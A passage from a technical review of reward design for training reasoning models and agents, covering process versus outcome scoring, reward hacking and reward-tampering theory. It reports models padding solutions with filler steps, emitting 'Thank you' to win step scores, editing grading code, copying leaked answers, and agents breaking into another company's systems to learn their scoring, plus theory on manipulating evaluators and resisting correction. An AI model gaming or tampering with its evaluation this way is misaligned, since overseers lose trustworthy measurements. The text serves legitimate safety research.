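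The outcome scorer had learned from different solutions, though, and about ten times as many. To make a fair comparison, Lightman and colleagues let the large process scorer stand in for the human labellers and trained smaller scorers on identical sets of solutions. They labelled these solutions in three ways:

- The large scorer judged each step up to the first mistake.
- The large scorer judged only whether the whole solution was sound.
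- A program checked only the final answer.

Step labels produced the best small scorer, and the final-answer check produced the worst. The two outcome baselines separate two weaknesses of outcome supervision. Solutions that reach the right answer by mistake pass a final-answer check, though the large scorer's overall verdict can reject them. But even the overall verdict doesn't show where a bad solution went wrong. Lightman and colleagues regard the overall verdict as the more relevant baseline because the problem of lucky answers is arguably exaggerated in MATH. They also think the 2022 result is consistent with theirs, since in their data a little process feedback performed about as well as a lot of outcome feedback.

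### Choosing a finished solution is an easier test

Lightman and colleagues used their scorer only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. When a scorer is used this way, a flaw in it does harm only if one of the sampled solutions happens to trigger it. If one solution in a million does, a batch of 1,860 will contain one about 0.2% of the time. Training on the scores changes what the model writes. If solutions slightly closer to the flaw score slightly higher, each round of training makes them more common, and the next round builds on that shift. A scorer that is excellent for selection can therefore be harmful as a reward.

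Selection and training also tend to combine step scores differently. When selection multiplies the scores, an extra step can only lower a solution's score. Three steps scored 0.98 each give 0.94, and thirteen give 0.77. Reinforcement learning normally adds rewards, so the same solutions get 2.94 and 12.74.

When collection of the step labels began, labellers chose among several candidates for the next step, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Lightman and colleagues report that these solutions often got stuck in endless neutral steps, which were reasonable but made frustratingly slow progress. Because a step can be correct without helping, solutions could stall this way even though no model was training against the labels at that point.

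Uesato and colleagues trained a model against a process scorer one step at a time. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest score and continued from there, for at most 15 steps. They then trained the model to imitate the finished solutions. They did not add up the step scores, so a longer solution had no advantage. This model got 12.9% of final answers wrong and had reasoning errors in 3.8% of its right answers. A model that started from the same point and was trained against the outcome scorer did about the same (12.7% and 3.4%).

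### Why DeepSeek-R1 used no learned scorer for reasoning

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without step scores. A program rewarded it for correct answers in mathematics, for code that passed tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

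DeepSeek says it left out learned reward models because its researchers had observed that they are "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. The second reason follows partly from the first, since a developer who keeps using a reward model has to retrain it as the model being trained finds its flaws.

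Both reasons apply to learned outcome scorers as well as learned process scorers, and DeepSeek used neither for reasoning tasks. The experiment is therefore evidence for checking answers with a program when possible, but it doesn't show that scoring outcomes is better than scoring steps. DeepSeek still needed learned scorers for tasks such as writing, where no program can check the result. It used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

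### Padding a solution with needless steps

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) had already shown an example of this kind of hacking in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, giving it 5 points for a right answer plus a process reward model's score, between 0 and 1, for every step.

The model learned to write large numbers of short, useless steps. In one solution, it wrote five ordinary steps that scored between 0.93 and 0.98, then added "steps" consisting of a single word or an emoji until there were 146 in total. The scorer rated the filler low, at 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score increases the sum, and 39 filler steps at 0.13 add up to more than the reward for a right answer.

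The way Gao and colleagues trained their scorer probably made this worse. They used a version of success counting that labelled a step correct if any of eight continuations from it reached the right answer. A useless step usually passes that test because the model can still reach the right answer without using it.

They tried two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything positive:

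reward for a step = min(score − η, 0).

A good step then earns 0 and a poor one loses points, so the model can't gain by adding steps. Differencing subtracts the next step's score from the current one:

reward for step k = score of step k − score of step k+1.

The last step gets no step reward, and the one before it keeps its full score. If the scores before the last step are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. These add up to 0.9 from the first step onwards and 0.8 from the second. Later step scores cancel out, so each step is reinforced by its own score plus the reward for a right answer. Differencing therefore makes training myopic about step scores but not about the final answer. As in potential-based shaping, the sum telescopes, but here the total still depends on the first step's score, which the model can influence.

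| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9 |
| Right answer only | 30.6 |
| Right answer + learned outcome score | 30.6 |
| Right answer + step scores | 11.2 |
| Right answer + clipped step scores | 30.3 |
| Right answer + differenced step scores | 30.7 |
| Right answer + step scores with both repairs | 31.4 |

The figure for unrepaired step scores comes from the first of five passes through the data, before accuracy fell further. The repairs clearly prevent this collapse. It is less certain that the repaired scores improve on rewarding right answers alone, because the gain of 0.8 points could easily be chance. The gain was 1.2 points when the model wrote its answers with some randomness instead of always choosing the most likely word. Gao and colleagues report gains in nearly all their comparisons across six models, the largest of which had 7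 billion parameters.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

DeepSeek's paper lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to training on the sum of the step scores. Suppose a sound solution has three steps that each score 0.8, while a padded one has ten steps that each score 0.5. The sums are 2.4 and 5.0, so training favours the padded solution. The minimum scores are 0.8 and 0.5, which favour the sound one. Developers who use a process reward model to select solutions often take the minimum already, and PURE, the method from *Stop Summation*, uses it in training too.

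The table compares the ways of combining scores, and adds a solution whose padding scores as well as its real steps.

| Method | Three sound steps at 0.8 | Ten padding steps at 0.5 | Three sound steps, then ten padding steps at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.4 | 5.0 | 10.4 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Clipped at 0.8, then summed | 0 | −3.0 | 0 |
| Differenced, then summed | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

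PURE sets the return for the lowest-scoring step, and for every step before it, to that step's score. Later steps get a return of 0. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight close to 1 for the lowest-scoring step and close to 0 for the others, then add up the results with ordinary training code.

Their step scorer learned from the human labels that Lightman and colleagues had collected. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, it scored 57.5 out of 100, about the same as an earlier scorer trained on the same labels. Training on the sum of its scores collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average accuracy on five competition-level benchmarks had fallen to about 30%, from 39.5% before training. Training on the minimum of the scores instead, with no reward for right answers, raised average accuracy to 49.3%, slightly above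 the 48.3% from rewarding right answers. On one of the benchmarks, it reached the same accuracy as rewarding right answers in about 30% as many updates.

Cheng and colleagues describe three ways in which models exploited the step scores.

Opening steps that set out a plan scored well, while attempts at the solution often contained errors and scored badly. Adding up the scores made the opening steps more likely and the attempts less likely, until the model only planned. Using the minimum score instead of the sum prevents this.

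In one case, the model learned to put its whole solution into one very long step, which defeats the purpose of scoring steps. The cause was the baseline, the average that training subtracts to judge whether a response is better than others to the same question. This version subtracted the average step reward once for every step, so if two solutions had the same total reward, the one with more steps lost more. A baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps fixed the problem.

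Instead of answering, the model replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The scorer rates each step from only the text so far, whether or not anything follows, so it gave these replies high scores. Using the minimum step score does not prevent this, because the replies contain no bad step. If the scorer gives "Thank you" 0.9, that reply beats the sound solution at 0.8.

This last failure appeared in every run that used step scores alone, even with the minimum. In one of them, the number of right answers fell sharply at update 270 while the step scores kept rising. Rewarding right answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems, and relying on step scores for the rest, kept training stable and raised average accuracy to 53.3%. This combination led rewarding right answers on all 8,000 problems by five points, but most of that lead comes from one small benchmark, AMC23,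 where it scored 82.5% compared with 60.0%. With two other starting models, the combination led by 3.8 and 2.7 points.

### A critic that repeats itself

A study from January 2026 shows the same pattern outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write a critique comparing two responses and say which is better. The models received a reward for a correct verdict, and a larger one if the main points of their critique also matched those of a human critique.

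Wang and colleagues first measured how well the model's critiques matched the human's by how many of the human's points the model mentioned, and the model produced too many criticisms. They switched to a measure that also penalises points the human had not made. Late in long training runs, the model began repeating identical critiques. Its responses became extremely long and its critique reward rose, while its outcome reward fell. They responded by instructing the language model that compares the critiques to check for repetition first.

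In their main method, a critique gets no reward unless the verdict is correct. This reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a correct verdict gets 1 point and a matching critique adds 1 more. A model with 80% correct verdicts, half of them with matching critiques, averages 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 points. A model with only 70% correct verdicts, but matching critiques for 90% of those, averages more, at 0.7 + 0.63 = 1.33 points.

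### Mixing step scores with a check on the answer

Step scores can be computed without a learned model. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) compared each step's calculation with those in GSM8K's reference solutions and rewarded the share that matched. They trained a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) on this reward, on the final answer, or on a weighted mixture of the two.

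| Weight on steps / answer | Accuracy (%) | Logically valid reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 63.7 | 22 |
| 90 / 10 | 61.1 | 60 |
| 50 / 50 | 57.4 | not reported |
| 10 / 90 | 49.3 | not reported |
| 0 / 100 | 53.8 | 40 |

Rewarding steps alone gave the most right answers, ten points more than rewarding answers alone. But its solutions were valid least often and differed most in length from the reference solutions, which contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that it improved reasoning. The accuracy figures come from one training run per table row, and the validity figures from only 45 questions. The step reward also includes much of the outcome reward, because the last calculation in a reference solution usually produces the answer. The result applies to a small model with a worked solution for every training problem, and the experiments didn't test a learned scorer.

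When developers have only final answers and a learned step scorer, they can give priority to the answers. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses ordinary GRPO when some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong. It uses step scores only when every attempt fails, because GRPO then has no correct attempt to compare with the others. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in the study failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

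Their experiments with this model separate the effect of the gate from the effect of the step credit:

| Training method | Average accuracy on six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|
| Final answers only (GRPO) | 24.8 |
| Product of step scores, always on | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores, only when all attempts fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit, always on | 21.7 |
| VeriGate's step credit, only when all attempts fail | 27.8 |

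The gate matters more than how the scores are combined. Even the crude method of multiplying the scores does better than rewarding final answers alone when the gate is used. Multiplying them without the gate ruins the small model's performance, although a 7-billion-parameter model lost only about one point. VeriGate outperforms GRPO by 3.0 points with the small model and 1.6 with the larger one. The paper's headline figures of 20% and 12% are averages of the relative gains. More than two thirds of the small model's gain comes from one benchmark of competition questions.

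Agrawal and colleagues also checked for hacking with a second step scorer that was not used in training. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 on a set of hard problems with the scorer it had trained against, but 0.03 with the independent one. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests that its steps really were better. Both models still got fewer than 2% of the answers right.

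VeriGate's credit for a step is the sum of the scores from that step to the end, minus the average of these sums across all steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising all the sums by the same amount, or multiplying them by the same positive factor, has no effect on training. Padding a single solution can affect training, because it raises the sums for that solution alone. For example, in a group of two failed attempts, each might have three steps scored 0.8, with one attempt adding ten padding steps scored 0.5. The sum from the first step is then 2.4 for the short attempt and 7.4 for the padded one, and the group average is about 3.3. Training therefore discourages every step of the short attempt and encourages the three real steps and first four padding steps of the other. This can happen only when every attempt in the group fails, because VeriGate switches the step scores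 off if any answer is right.

### Right answers by wrong reasoning

Checking only the final answer also rewards bad reasoning that happens to end correctly, a flaw that process supervision was meant to fix. Uesato and colleagues were particularly concerned about these reasoning errors because checking the answer can't filter them out. A student who wants to learn the method may be worse off with such a solution than with an obviously wrong one.

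How often models reach right answers through invalid reasoning depends heavily on how easy the answer is to guess. Wang and colleagues had a strong language model check several models' solutions to MATH problems against reference solutions, and found that right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. When the task was to judge which of two responses was better, flawed critiques accompanied 26% of the correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% of those from a smaller specialised model.

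Guessing can produce rates like these. Suppose a model properly works out which response is better 60% of the time and guesses otherwise. Half of its guesses are right, so it gives the correct verdict 80% of the time, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. A blind guess at a three-digit number would almost never be right. For problems with answers like that, checking the final answer now gives a fairly reliable signal about the reasoning too. It doesn't for yes-or-no questions, and developers often remove these from training data or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer.

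An answer check can still reward unwanted text. In one run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, and the model started producing long, highly repetitive solutions that ended with the right answer. The answer checker accepted them, and training collapsed within five updates. When the researchers gave repetitive solutions no reward, the model produced forms of repetition that their detector missed.

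### Learning to judge steps from outcomes alone

If bad steps usually lead to wrong answers, a judge trained to predict whether an answer is right has an incentive to check the steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses this incentive to train a step scorer without step labels. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, marks each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the whole solution is correct. It earns a reward only for that final verdict.

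Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter judge from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100. A scorer trained on the human step labels of 2023 got 56.5, while GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude 4.7 Opus both got about 79 without special training for the task. Written reasoning was essential to the gain, since a related model improved by 13.9 points with it and 0.7 without it.

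Fan and colleagues also derive a lower limit on how much the judge's reasoning must reveal about which steps are correct. In bits of information, it is at least

uncertainty about the verdict before reasoning − uncertainty due to wrong verdicts − uncertainty about the verdict that remains even when every step's correctness is known.

Suppose a judge starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a solution is right, meaning it has no idea either way. If 10% of its final verdicts are wrong, at most 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. When the steps fully determine whether the solution is right, the judge's reasoning must therefore contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps. But if 0.5 bits of uncertainty would remain even with perfect knowledge of the steps, that minimum drops to 0.03 bits, so an accurate verdict guarantees almost nothing about how much information the judge's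 reasoning contains about the steps.

Agent tasks are closer to the second case. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, even if every action it took was reasonable. On a test of finding the first wrong step in agent runs, the same method raised the 4-billion-parameter judge's accuracy only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

These tests cover finding errors and choosing among finished solutions, which are easier than providing the reward for a model that is learning to solve problems. A judge can also learn to give correct verdicts without checking steps well. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older 7-billion-parameter model, was trained as a judge, its verdicts improved quickly, but its ability to find the first wrong step peaked early and then declined. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdicts stop improving and the judge's responses start getting shorter.

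## How an agent can change the evaluation that comes later

The models in the mathematics experiments could find text that fooled a scorer, but they could not change the scorer. An agent that acts over many steps may be able to change the criteria for success, the evaluator's beliefs about what happened, or the instrument that measures the result. Full-horizon training reinforces any such change that raises later scores, just as it reinforced the complaint-sorting agent's choice of an easy test sample.

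### Drawing the incentive

A causal influence diagram shows where such a gain is possible. It has a node for the agent's decision, a node for its reward and nodes for whatever else matters, with an arrow wherever one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the example of a system that recommends posts and gets its reward from clicks:

choice of posts → user's opinions → clicks

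choice of posts → clicks

The posts affect clicks directly, because users click on what interests them, and indirectly, because posts can change what users think. Suppose provocative posts make the user angrier, and the click rates are as follows (the numbers are made up):

| Posts shown | With the opinions that calm posts produce | With the opinions that provocative posts produce |
|---|---|---|
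| Calm | 30% | 10% |
| Provocative | 20% | 50% |

The system can choose calm posts and get 30%, or provocative posts and get 50%. To see how much it gains by changing opinions, keep the provocative posts but give the user the opinions that calm posts would have produced. The click rate falls from 50% to 20%. The system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if a substitution like this changes the expected reward under every optimal policy:

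expected reward with X as another decision would have left it ≠ expected reward.

In this example the effect on opinions decides which posts win. If opinions stayed calm, calm posts would get more clicks.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward. When there is such a path, whether the incentive exists and how strong it is depend on the numerical values in the model. The user's original opinions are not on a path, because the system can't affect them, even if doing so would be useful. Side effects that don't influence the reward are not on a path either, so a system can do harm without having a control incentive to do it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a later paper on what it means for an agent to intend an outcome, gives the same graphical criterion.

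Designers can remove the path through opinions by rewarding the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would make. Calm posts then score higher, 30% to 20%. The prediction must leave out the effect of earlier posts on the user, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

In a run with several steps, the path that matters is

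first action → evaluator at step two → second reward.

With a full horizon, this path exists whether the evaluator scores every step or only the result. (Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about what happens to such incentives under one-step training.)

### A child who chooses which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn their criteria for success while they are already acting on them. A reward-learning process, ρ, takes a complete history h and gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that each candidate R is the right reward function. The agent chooses the policy with the highest average, over the histories it might produce, of

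Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h), summed over the candidates R.

This formula uses the history both as evidence about the criteria and as the behaviour being scored. An agent can therefore raise its score by meeting the criteria better or by acting in ways that change them.

In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The banker reward function, R_B, gives 10 points, and the doctor reward function, R_D, gives 1. How much the child can gain by choosing whom to ask depends on what the parents would say:

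| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, either one equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin flip | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker", the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

A process is unriggable if, after every partial history, nothing the agent does next changes the expected final reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. In the first two rows, this average is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child asks. In the third row, the child chooses its own reward function by choosing a parent, so the process is riggable.

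A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, μ, which the agent can discover but not alter:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the second row shows that an unriggable process can still be influenceable. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child would become certain that banking is right if it asked the mother, or that medicine is right if it asked the father. No fixed fact about that family could make both conclusions correct.

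With a riggable process, an agent may even accept a loss under every reward function it is considering. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under both reward functions. In the third row, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never accepts such a loss, meaning that no other policy is certain to do better under every candidate reward function. For any riggable process, they show that some relabelling of the reward functions makes the best policy accept one.

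### An average that no policy can move

When a process is unriggable, a designer can calculate the expected final reward function at any partial history without knowing what the agent will do next. Call it e(h). For any next action a,

Σ P(o | h, a) · e(h, a, o) = e(h), summed over the possible observations o.

This holds because e(h) already averages over everything that might follow, and that average is the same for every policy, including one that begins with a. A sequence with this property is called a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, because no betting strategy changes the expected amount after the next bet. In the second row of the table, the weight on R_B starts at 0.5 and moves to 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average stays at 0.5.

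A riggable process has no such e(h). Before the child in the third row asks anyone, the expected weight on R_B is 1 if the child will ask the mother and 0 if the child will ask the father. To judge the unfinished run by the criteria that will eventually apply, an evaluator would first have to predict the agent's next move.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, suggest a test for manipulation. The agent may follow a policy only if it expects the scorer's future beliefs about the right reward function to match the scorer's current beliefs on average. Ordinary learning from evidence passes the test, because a scorer who could predict which way the evidence would push their beliefs should have changed them already.

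But an agent can still manipulate its evaluation when the average is fixed, as a chess example from Armstrong and colleagues shows. A coin flip decides which side the agent plays and which reward function it gets. Before the flip, the agent can swap the reward functions without swapping sides.

| Coin | Agent plays | Normal reward function | Reward function after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | White | 1 if White wins, otherwise 0 | 0 if White wins, otherwise 1 |
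| Tails | Black | 0 if White wins, otherwise 1 | 1 if White wins, otherwise 0 |

The agent has a 50% chance of getting each reward function with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable and the swap leaves the average belief unchanged. But the swap changes which reward function goes with which side, so the agent then gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning against a good opponent.

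Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history, although it may need a larger set of possible environments. The new environments predict the same observations as the old ones. For the parents whose answers are separate coin flips, one such process is:

| What the parents would say | Reward function fixed by the environment |
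|---|---|
| Both "banker" | 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D |
| Both "doctor" | 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B |
| Different careers | 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D |

If the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the average of the first and last rows is R_B, as in the original process. The best behaviour is the same in both processes, because an agent's choices depend only on the expected reward function.

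The theorem therefore offers limited reassurance, because making the criteria depend on fixed facts helps only if they are the right facts. The chess process also has an uninfluenceable equivalent, if the possible environments include ones where the coin lands differently depending on whether the agent swaps. Under that equivalent, the agent still does best by swapping and losing.

### Judging by what the criteria would have been

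Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to judge the agent by the criteria that would have existed if it had acted differently. They compare three instructions about a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must follow what someone wrote an hour ago, it can't change the criteria. If it must follow what the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the message itself. If it must follow what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched it on, it gains nothing by writing a message.

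To apply this to any reward-learning process, the designer picks a default policy. In each possible environment, the right reward function is the one the process would have learned if the agent had followed the default policy. The agent then chooses its actual behaviour to score well on that function.

One experiment tests the idea on a small grid. Money is worth 10 points to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 point to a doctor, and each move subtracts 0.1 points. An agent that asks neither parent remains evenly split between the two reward functions. The default policy walks to the mother, so the right career is whichever one she would name. The table gives the value of the best policy each kind of agent can learn.

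| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own criteria | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Separate coin flips | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
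| The same career, either one equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer is predictable, because only asking makes the banker reward function count in full. In the second row, it avoids asking because the answer would lower its score. Someone who looked only at the agent's own criteria would see 4.9 points and conclude it was doing better than the counterfactual agent, which gets 0.9.

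The remedy requires a sensible default policy and a good prediction of what would have happened under it. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must decide a great deal in advance. This is a serious drawback, because people often want to correct an agent after seeing what it does.

People's preferences change, sometimes for good reasons and sometimes because the system serving them influenced them, so there may also be no neutral choice of which preferences to judge the system by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways to define alignment when preferences change, and finds that each may permit undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

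### Replacing the scorer or deceiving it

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates two ways an agent can interfere with a reward. The agent can change the program that calculates the reward or the information that the program receives. The paper's examples use a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At every step, the intended reward is the number of diamonds in that area minus the number of rocks.

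In the first example, the program at first mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user standing on the grid corrects the mistake if the agent passes by, but the agent can also step on squares that change the reward settings. A standard agent does best by setting the reward for both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3 points per step, while the intended reward is −1.

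In the second example, the program counts the diamonds in the agent's latest camera image. The agent can visit a certain square to add a fake diamond to the image, as if it had stuck a small picture on the lens. It can fill its view with fakes and then look at the goal area.

A reward based on the whole history can avoid rewarding fake diamonds. The latest image may look perfect, but the history includes the visits to the square that produced the fakes, so the program can give no reward for any run that contains those visits. Everitt and colleagues show that a history-based reward can always avoid this problem if some deterministic policy reliably does the task, because the program can reward the agent for as long as it follows that policy. On this grid, that means one step up, one step to the right and then stopping. They admit that this is impractical, because a designer who could write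 such a reward could usually program the behaviour directly. A useful version would have to reward success reached by many different routes.

A history-based reward doesn't solve the problem if the agent can replace the program that calculates it. Suppose the original program would deduct 100 points at the end of any run in which the agent had changed the settings. If the agent replaces that program before the run ends, the new one calculates the final score and doesn't deduct the points, even though the history still shows that the agent changed the settings.

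One solution is for the agent to evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now, even for steps that a different function will score. It then gains no reward by installing one that gives higher rewards. But it may still resist correction. If the agent takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. If it instead plans as though its present function will govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user. The user then corrects the program, and the agent collects diamonds. But an agent with this second design also won't protect its reward function from accidents or other people.

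### What an earlier or later evaluation changes

An evaluator can score a run early or late, and can also apply earlier or later criteria to it. Everitt and Hutter compare three sets of criteria for a scorer that keeps learning from human feedback:

| The scorer judges a plan by | Does the agent gain by corrupting future feedback? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback received so far | Not directly | It ignores corrections that are still to come |
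| The feedback it will have received by the end | It may | The agent can plan to mislead the scorer |
| The feedback it would have received under a default policy | Not directly | The default policy may not produce the relevant feedback |

In one example, an agent has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, but its scorer hasn't learned this yet. If the agent plans by the scorer's present criteria, it steals and stops only after someone corrects the scorer. If it plans by the criteria the scorer will have later, it may not steal, because it expects the correction. But the same foresight would let it plan to give the scorer misleading data. The approach in the first row is also safe only if the agent ignores how future feedback will change its own behaviour. Otherwise it has a reason to stop people from giving that feedback.

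If the evaluator scores each step as it happens, an agent that later replaces the evaluator can't change the scores it already has. If the evaluator gives a single score at the end, an agent that replaces it just before the last step controls the score for the whole run. However, an evaluator that scores at the end with a complete and accurate record can connect early steps that looked harmless to their later effects, unless the agent has misled it about those effects.

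If training adds up the rewards, later gains can again outweigh an early penalty. Suppose the original program deducts 10 points when the agent changes the settings, and the change then adds 2 points to every later step (3 instead of 1, on the rocks-and-diamonds grid). Without discounting, tampering raises the total reward whenever more than five steps remain. The designer can raise the penalty, but longer runs need larger penalties.

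### Evidence from current language models

These theories describe the best policy for an agent that understands its situation, but real training may not find such policies. The direct evidence on whether it does comes mostly from small tests. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters that graded their own work on three tasks. The models inflated their grades when the grades determined their reward, but not when the grades had no effect on it.

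Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave language models text versions of older safety tests. In one, an agent can water tomatoes or enter a square that makes all of them look watered. GPT-5-mini scored 13.3 when measured by the tomatoes that looked watered and 3.4 when measured by those it had watered. This is weak evidence of deliberate tampering, because the prompt never mentioned the goal. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.0 on both measures.

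*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, May 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks, such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results don't describe the strongest systems of late 2026. The share of runs with an exploit ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with OpenAI's o3 at 11.8%. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's base model but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited the tests in 0.6% of runs. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

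Some of these exploits changed the evaluation. Models edited the code that measured their results, and this kind of tampering was o3's most common exploit. Other exploits left the evaluation unchanged. Skipping or faking required steps accounted for 31% of exploits, and using leaked information for 24%. In one run, o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them, which took two tool calls instead of about eight.

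Exploits became much more frequent when tasks formed chains of five steps. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step was the first one the grader checked against hidden data, so the agent couldn't verify its own work. Making the tasks harder without changing the opportunities for cheating raised o3's exploit rate from 11.8% to 19.6%. Protecting the grading files and checking each step more strictly reduced the average exploit rate across models from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate hardly changed (83.2% and 82.8%).

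More recent agents have put far more effort into studying their evaluators. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents broke into another company's systems during an OpenAI evaluation that July, mainly to learn how they would be scored.

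## The argument for supervising process instead of outcomes

An agent gains nothing by tampering with a result if the result never affects its training. Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents builds on this idea. A goal-directed agent takes the action it expects to lead to the best outcome, while an approval-directed agent takes the action it expects an overseer to rate highest after considering it at length. The overseer can think about the likely consequences, but the agent gets no reward for the consequences themselves. An agent pursuing a mistaken goal has a reason to resist correction, but an approval-directed agent has no reason to defend its overseer's mistakes.

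In 2022, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, a non-profit lab that was developing an AI research assistant, turned this into a general argument about how to build AI systems. Ought credited any new ideas in it mainly to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato, whose comparison of process and outcome feedback on school mathematics appeared the same year. The argument has four premises:

1. A capable system trained on outcomes will game the outcome measure.
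2. For many important tasks, outcomes arrive too late to train on.
3. People can break such tasks into short steps and judge each step on its merits.
4. Systems built from such steps can perform well enough to compete.

Stuhlmüller and Byun also claimed that early choices become locked in, so developers had to learn to build process-based systems before outcome-based ones took over.

### Two meanings of "process supervision"

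The term can mean scoring steps by any method, including by their results, or scoring them only on whether they look sensible beforehand. One of Ought's own examples, an AI that advises a business, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an online shop asks the advisor to reduce customer complaints. Correcting an error in the billing software would cut recorded complaints by 20%. Moving the complaint form to a page that few customers will find would cut them by 60%. (The numbers are made up.)

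| Who scores the proposal | Sees the result first? | Fix the billing error | Hide the form |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager who reads it | No | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A manager who counts complaints a month later | Yes | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| A model trained on complaint counts from past projects | No | 0.2 | 0.6 |

All three evaluators score a single step, but only the manager who reads the proposal in advance discourages hiding the form. The trained model doesn't see the result either, but it has learned from past results that hiding the form leads to fewer complaints, so it rewards the advisor for hiding it. The safety argument applies only if the evaluator's standards come from something other than the measure the agent could game. The success-counting scorers common in mathematics don't meet this condition.

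Ought also describes a compromise in which people first approve several actions, and a predictor of long-term results then selects among those that look about equally good. The hidden form would never reach the predictor, because the manager would already have rejected it.

### What is wrong with outcomes

Nobody knows how to specify an objective such as "avoid side effects that we would dislike if we understood them", so developers train on something they can measure instead. Ought argues that as systems improve, they will eventually find it easier to score well on that measure by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work.

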